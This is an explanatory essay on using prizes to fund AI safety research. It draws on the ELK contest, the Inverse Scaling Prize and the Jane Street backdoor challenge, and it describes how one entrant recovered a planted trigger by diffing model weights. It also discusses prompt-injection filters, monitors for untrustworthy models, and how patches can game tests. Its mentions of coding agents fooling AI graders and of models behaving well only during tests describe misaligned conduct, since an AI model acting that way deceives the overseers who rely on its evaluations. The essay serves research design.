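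Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a new training method that handled every situation the center had already listed as one where known methods would fail. The center deliberately paid for partial answers, so a method qualified even if the center could then think of another situation that broke it. An especially promising new idea could earn $50,000. As people learned to pass the test, the center made it harder by publishing new counterexamples that later entries also had to handle.

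The Alignment Research Center awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of the first 25 people to enter its ELK contest, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, it had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, according to its *ELK prize results*. Nobody won a $50,000 prize. Several entries contained ideas or counterexamples new to the center, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals were more alike than it had expected.

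The Alignment Research Center also wanted to help newcomers understand the problem, and the contest seems to have been better at this than at producing solutions. The center later described a question from its own research as central to its approach to ELK: how to formalize the assumption that two things are unrelated until there is evidence of a connection.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

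Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, rewarded people for finding important tasks on which larger models do worse, since such tasks may reveal bad behavior that training encourages. The prize did not reward fixing these failures.

The organizers planned one grand prize, five second prizes and ten third prizes, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize*. They received more than 80 entries and gave 11 third prizes. *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* explains that no entry revealed a problem robust and important enough for the grand prize.

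In one winning task, called hindsight neglect, the model had to say whether a bet had been a good idea when a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win. Larger models did worse at this until GPT-4 reversed the trend in March 2023, as a comment on *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* pointed out. Within five months of the contest's close, an ordinary new model had overcome one of the failures the contest had paid people to find.

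### Hidden triggers and confident wrong answers

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street launched a contest with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It offered $50,000 for finding the prompts that set off hidden behavior in language models. Jane Street had trained a backdoor into a small warm-up model and three much larger ones.

*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 100 people entered the challenge. According to Jane Street's results, which tushard includes in the post *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up trigger, three found the trigger for one large model, and nobody found the triggers for the other two.

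*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by saladino93, describes how to solve the warm-up. The entrant identified the public model Jane Street had started from and subtracted its parameters from those of the altered version, which left only Jane Street's change. Adding about five times that change to the original model made the backdoor so strong that the model kept reciting the golden ratio in words. That suggested a mathematical trigger, and asking for digits of pi produced the same behavior. The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi.

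The large model that three people solved took a starting position in the Game of Life and worked out the next one. The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors.

Some entrants were sure of answers that turned out to be wrong. In March, after six weeks of work, Kruger announced triggers for all four models, along with tests that seemed to confirm them, but all four were wrong. Kruger's analysis had found the dots and letter O's of the Game of Life grid, but Kruger had dismissed them as noise. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, another team's answer for the same model passed two control experiments but did not match the official trigger either.

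Experts who did not know the triggers might easily have accepted these answers. Jane Street could reject them because it had planted the triggers, but nobody has an answer key for whether a real model is aligned.

### Prizes in other fields

The best-known successful prize is probably the one for the driverless car race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The goal, finishing a desert course, was hard to reach but easy to check. No vehicle finished in 2004, but a team from Stanford won the following year.

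*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 inducement prizes. Twelve had paid out in full, one had paid out in part, two had ended without a winner, and three were still running. Those that paid out in full took a median of three years. Cuéllar and colleagues consider the success rate high, but they chose the examples, and 15 of the 18 came from one foundation, XPRIZE. An award also doesn't show that the prize was the reason somebody met the target.

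XPRIZE has had trouble when success depended on judgment. In one contest it added rules partway through, and many teams dropped out. It then awarded no grand prize, because the finalists who had met its objective criteria failed a subjective assessment. The teams were furious. But vague criteria do not necessarily keep people away. In XPRIZE's current contest on desalinating seawater, judges will assess sustainability as well as cost, and 143 teams have qualified.

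A large prize may matter less than one would expect. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model resolved a famous question about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. The question had carried a $1 million prize since 2000, but OpenAI was earning that much about every 13 minutes, so the money is very unlikely to have been its motive.

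Rethink Priorities, a research group, studied a much larger prize for alignment in 2022. It guessed that the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics had attracted 7 million hours of work, and that a well-run alignment prize might attract one-fortieth as much, or 175,000 hours. At that rate, a $1 billion prize would cost about $5,700 per hour of work. A $100 million prize that drew the same people would cost about $570 per hour. One junior researcher produced the estimate in about 16 hours, including the writing, and later doubted that the Millennium problems were a good comparison.

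Rethink Priorities found a more basic obstacle in that alignment researchers did not agree on a question worth $1 billion. It also noted that a prize's size was only weakly linked to its prestige. A commenter on Delaney's 2026 essay about prizes agreed, arguing that organizers do better by seeking out entrants, making it easy to take part and giving quick feedback. The commenter also suggested an annual "Nobel prize for ai safety", valued mainly for its prestige. Another commenter replied that money can help create prestige.

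### How large a prize has to be

The decision rule for patches and fixes shows how uncertainty raises the price. In the original example, the fix costs 200 and is worth 68 to the company, so a prize of 132 is enough if success is certain. If the research has only an even chance of working, the company spends 200 either way and collects the 68 and the prize half the time. It breaks even when

0.5 × (68 + prize) = 200

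which requires a prize of 332. The funder would pay this half the time, for an average of 166. A grant of 166 at the start would also be enough. So the prize costs the funder no less on average if the company would have done the work honestly either way. Its advantage is that the funder doesn't have to know whom to trust, or how likely the research is to succeed. But researchers who dislike risk will want more than 332.

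An independent research team may gain nothing from the fix except the prize. Suppose two such teams each spend 200 and each have an even chance of success, with a coin toss to decide the winner if both succeed. Each team has a 0.25 chance of being the only one to succeed and a 0.125 chance of winning the toss after both succeed, so its total chance of winning is 0.375. To break even on average, it needs a prize of 200 / 0.375, or about 533.

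| Teams | Each team's chance of winning | Prize needed | Total spent on research | Chance that anyone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 533 | 400 | 75% |
| 3 | 29% | 686 | 600 | 88% |
| 5 | 19% | 1,032 | 1,000 | 97% |

More teams make success more likely, but each one adds less. The fix is worth about 447 to society. A second team raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, which is worth about 112, less than the 200 it spends. If three companies could all use the fix, it would be worth about 1,342. The second team would then add about 335, more than it spends, but a third would add only about 168. Teams with similar ideas add even less, and the ELK contest attracted many similar ideas.

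### Secrecy, repeated work and money up front

Teams competing for a prize have a reason to hide what they learn, and others then waste time rediscovering it. Rivalry over credit can also encourage secrecy. OpenAI's result on fluid flow led to accusations from Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related problems with someone at Anthropic. Willison reports that Buckmaster and his collaborator hastily published their own results.

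Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results and useful failures, provided the winners share them. Vesuvius Challenge's *Open source prizes awarded* describes a similar approach in a contest to read ancient scrolls burned by a volcano. While still judging the grand prize, the organizers made payments of $3,000 for a shared mapping tool and for a ready-to-use code notebook. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports awards made partway through a contest for AI systems that play unfamiliar games, and explains the winners' methods. These payments add to the cost, and a team close to the grand prize may still prefer to keep its best idea secret.

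People without savings may not be able to compete. The large models in the Jane Street contest were about 600 gigabytes each. Entrants could use them through a free service, but it was slow and had daily limits, and saladino93 spent a few hundred euros on rented computers and got little from it. A contest that required training a model would cost entrants far more.

DARPA dealt with this in its AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems competed to find and repair software flaws. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, says each team received a budget for computing and language models. The top two teams spent the most on language models, and the third-place team spent roughly half as much. Cuéllar and colleagues propose pairing prizes with research centers funded for three to five years. A center could develop the test for a prize but could not win that prize.

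Investors could also back promising teams in exchange for a share of the winnings, much as they back startups. This would probably require prizes in the hundreds of millions or more, a believable test, and a funder that will still exist when somebody wins. The Future Fund, which promised the money for the Inverse Scaling Prize, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX about two weeks after the contest closed. Delaney advises using a funder with a very low risk of bankruptcy.

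### Paying later, when judges may be better

Delaney gives two reasons to promise money now and pay it years later. Advanced AI might be able to judge the work by then, which would save experts' time. And if the funder's investments grow quickly, the same money could buy more than twice as much.

A reader objected to the second argument. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher values £1 million today as much as £2 million next year, and will demand the larger sum for waiting. The funder gains from delay only if its investments grow faster than the researcher's. Most researchers probably can't invest as well as a large fund, but they also need money for rent while they wait.

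Coding agents have already learned to fool AI graders, and researchers could similarly learn to tailor their writing to AI judges. But AI judges would at least make it cheaper to re-examine old work with the benefit of hindsight.

Another reader proposed a $1 billion prize awarded in hindsight. Each of ten years would be judged by ten juries, meeting one year apart, and each jury would give $10 million to whoever had done most to make that year go well. Work that looked brilliant after one year might look useless after five, and later juries could take this into account. The reader admitted that the plan's success would depend on the choice of juries.

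### When a patch wins the prize

A funder may want a root-cause fix, but it can only pay for passing a test, and a patch may pass too. For example, the prompt-injection filter could have won a prize for its perfect score on a fixed test, even though it failed once attackers adapted.

Suppose a patch costs 20 to develop and is worth nothing to the company apart from the prize. With a prize of 332, a company that attempts the real fix breaks even. A patch with a 6% chance of passing the test also breaks even, since 6% of 332 is about 20. Any patch with a better chance is more profitable than the fix, so the test has to reject about 94% of patches.

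A larger prize helps a little. With a prize of 500, the company expects to make 84 from trying for the fix, and a patch is less profitable as long as the test stops at least 79% of patches. But a larger prize also attracts people who only know how to make patches, and the funder loses more each time a patch passes.

### Ways to catch a patch and what they cost

Organizers can keep the test secret. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) describes a $1 million prize for coding models in which the organizers planned to collect the test problems only after 616 teams had submitted their entries, so that no model could have practiced on them. This costs little when new problems keep appearing, as software bugs do, but someone has to create hidden faults in models. The team that zxsimon describes had heard that Jane Street used 20,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to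 train its backdoors. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that would be $50,000, as much as Jane Street's prize. The warm-up trigger was also broader than Jane Street intended and often worked on any mention of pi.

Secret tests require entrants to trust the organizers. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a contest whose organizers committed to the answer cryptographically beforehand, so that they could not change it later. The contest also included five decoy models, and the paper reports that a couple of published scanners rated a harmless model as more suspicious than the one with the hidden trigger.

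A challenge period would give other people time to break a winning method before the funder pays. The ELK contest did something similar with its growing list of counterexamples. People seem willing to look for failures. Durner reports that an OpenAI contest for finding flaws in its open model gpt-oss drew more than 600 submissions, and that staff from leading AI companies volunteered as jurors. Challengers would need rewards too, and someone would have to check their claims. The winner would also have to reveal the method, which may be unwise if a successful attack on it could help criminals. If nobody breaks the method, that may only mean that nobody tried very hard.

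Organizers can also penalize bad entries. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams lost points for incorrect repairs, and Trail of Bits believes its accuracy earned it second place. Penalties discourage guessing, as they do in tests for hallucination, but the organizers still have to recognize a wrong answer.

A funder could also withhold payment until the method works on a later model, much like the staged payments suggested for an advance market commitment. If survival and discounting are both 0.9, as in the decision rule, a prize worth 332 to a successful company today would have to rise to about 410 (332 / 0.81) to be worth the same. A patch that passes the first test half the time but survives to the next generation only one time in ten would then earn an average of about 18 (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 410), less than the 20 it cost to make. Without the delay, the same patch would earn an average of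 166.

So for an extra 78, the funder can accept a much weaker first test. This looks like the best value of the remedies, though the numbers are invented and a real patch might survive more often. The delay is hardest on teams without savings, so the funder might pay enough at the first test to cover their costs. The funder would also need a developer willing to try the method on its next model.

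Expert panels can judge work that no test captures. Delaney mentions a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that would pay only if a varied group of safety researchers agreed, with high certainty, that somebody had solved alignment. Independent judges would also make it easier for researchers to accept money from AI company employees. But Rethink Priorities doubted that outsiders would invest much effort if winning depended on a few alignment researchers liking their proposal. Entrants may try to guess what the judges want to hear. Panels also take up the time of experts who could be doing research. The wrong answers in the Jane Street contest show how convincing a mistake can be.

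### Which research suits a prize

The best targets for prizes are results that people can recognize without knowing in advance how to achieve them. The table applies this criterion to several kinds of safety research.

| Target | What a funder could test | How a patch might pass | Is a prize suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden faults in models | Secret models, some of them harmless | By detecting only the kinds of fault that people plant | Yes, with new models each round |
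| Devices that verify how a data center uses its chips | Whether attackers can defeat a prototype | By blocking only known tricks | Yes, for the prototype |
| Agents that resist prompt injection | Adaptive attacks, plus a minimum score on ordinary work | By training against familiar attacks | Yes, with a challenge period |
| Monitors for untrustworthy models | The share of harmful actions caught on a fixed computing budget | The monitor is itself a patch | Yes, if the funder wants a patch |
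| Good values that survive further training | Nothing that experts agree on | By behaving well during tests | Not yet |

Delaney favors verification hardware for similar reasons and thinks contests could work for monitors. Mathematical results are the easiest to check, but someone first has to state a theorem whose proof would make a real model safer. AI models may also solve such problems without a prize, now that one has resolved a mathematical question that had been open for decades.

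Grants make more sense for the last row of the table, perhaps with small awards afterward for the best published work. Delaney suggests limiting such awards to researchers outside the leading AI companies, who have more use for the money. A funder could also pay for research on the test itself and offer a large prize only after people had tried and failed to pass it with a patch. If funders instead offer prizes wherever a test already exists, much of the money will go to monitors and other patches, which companies already have reasons to buy.
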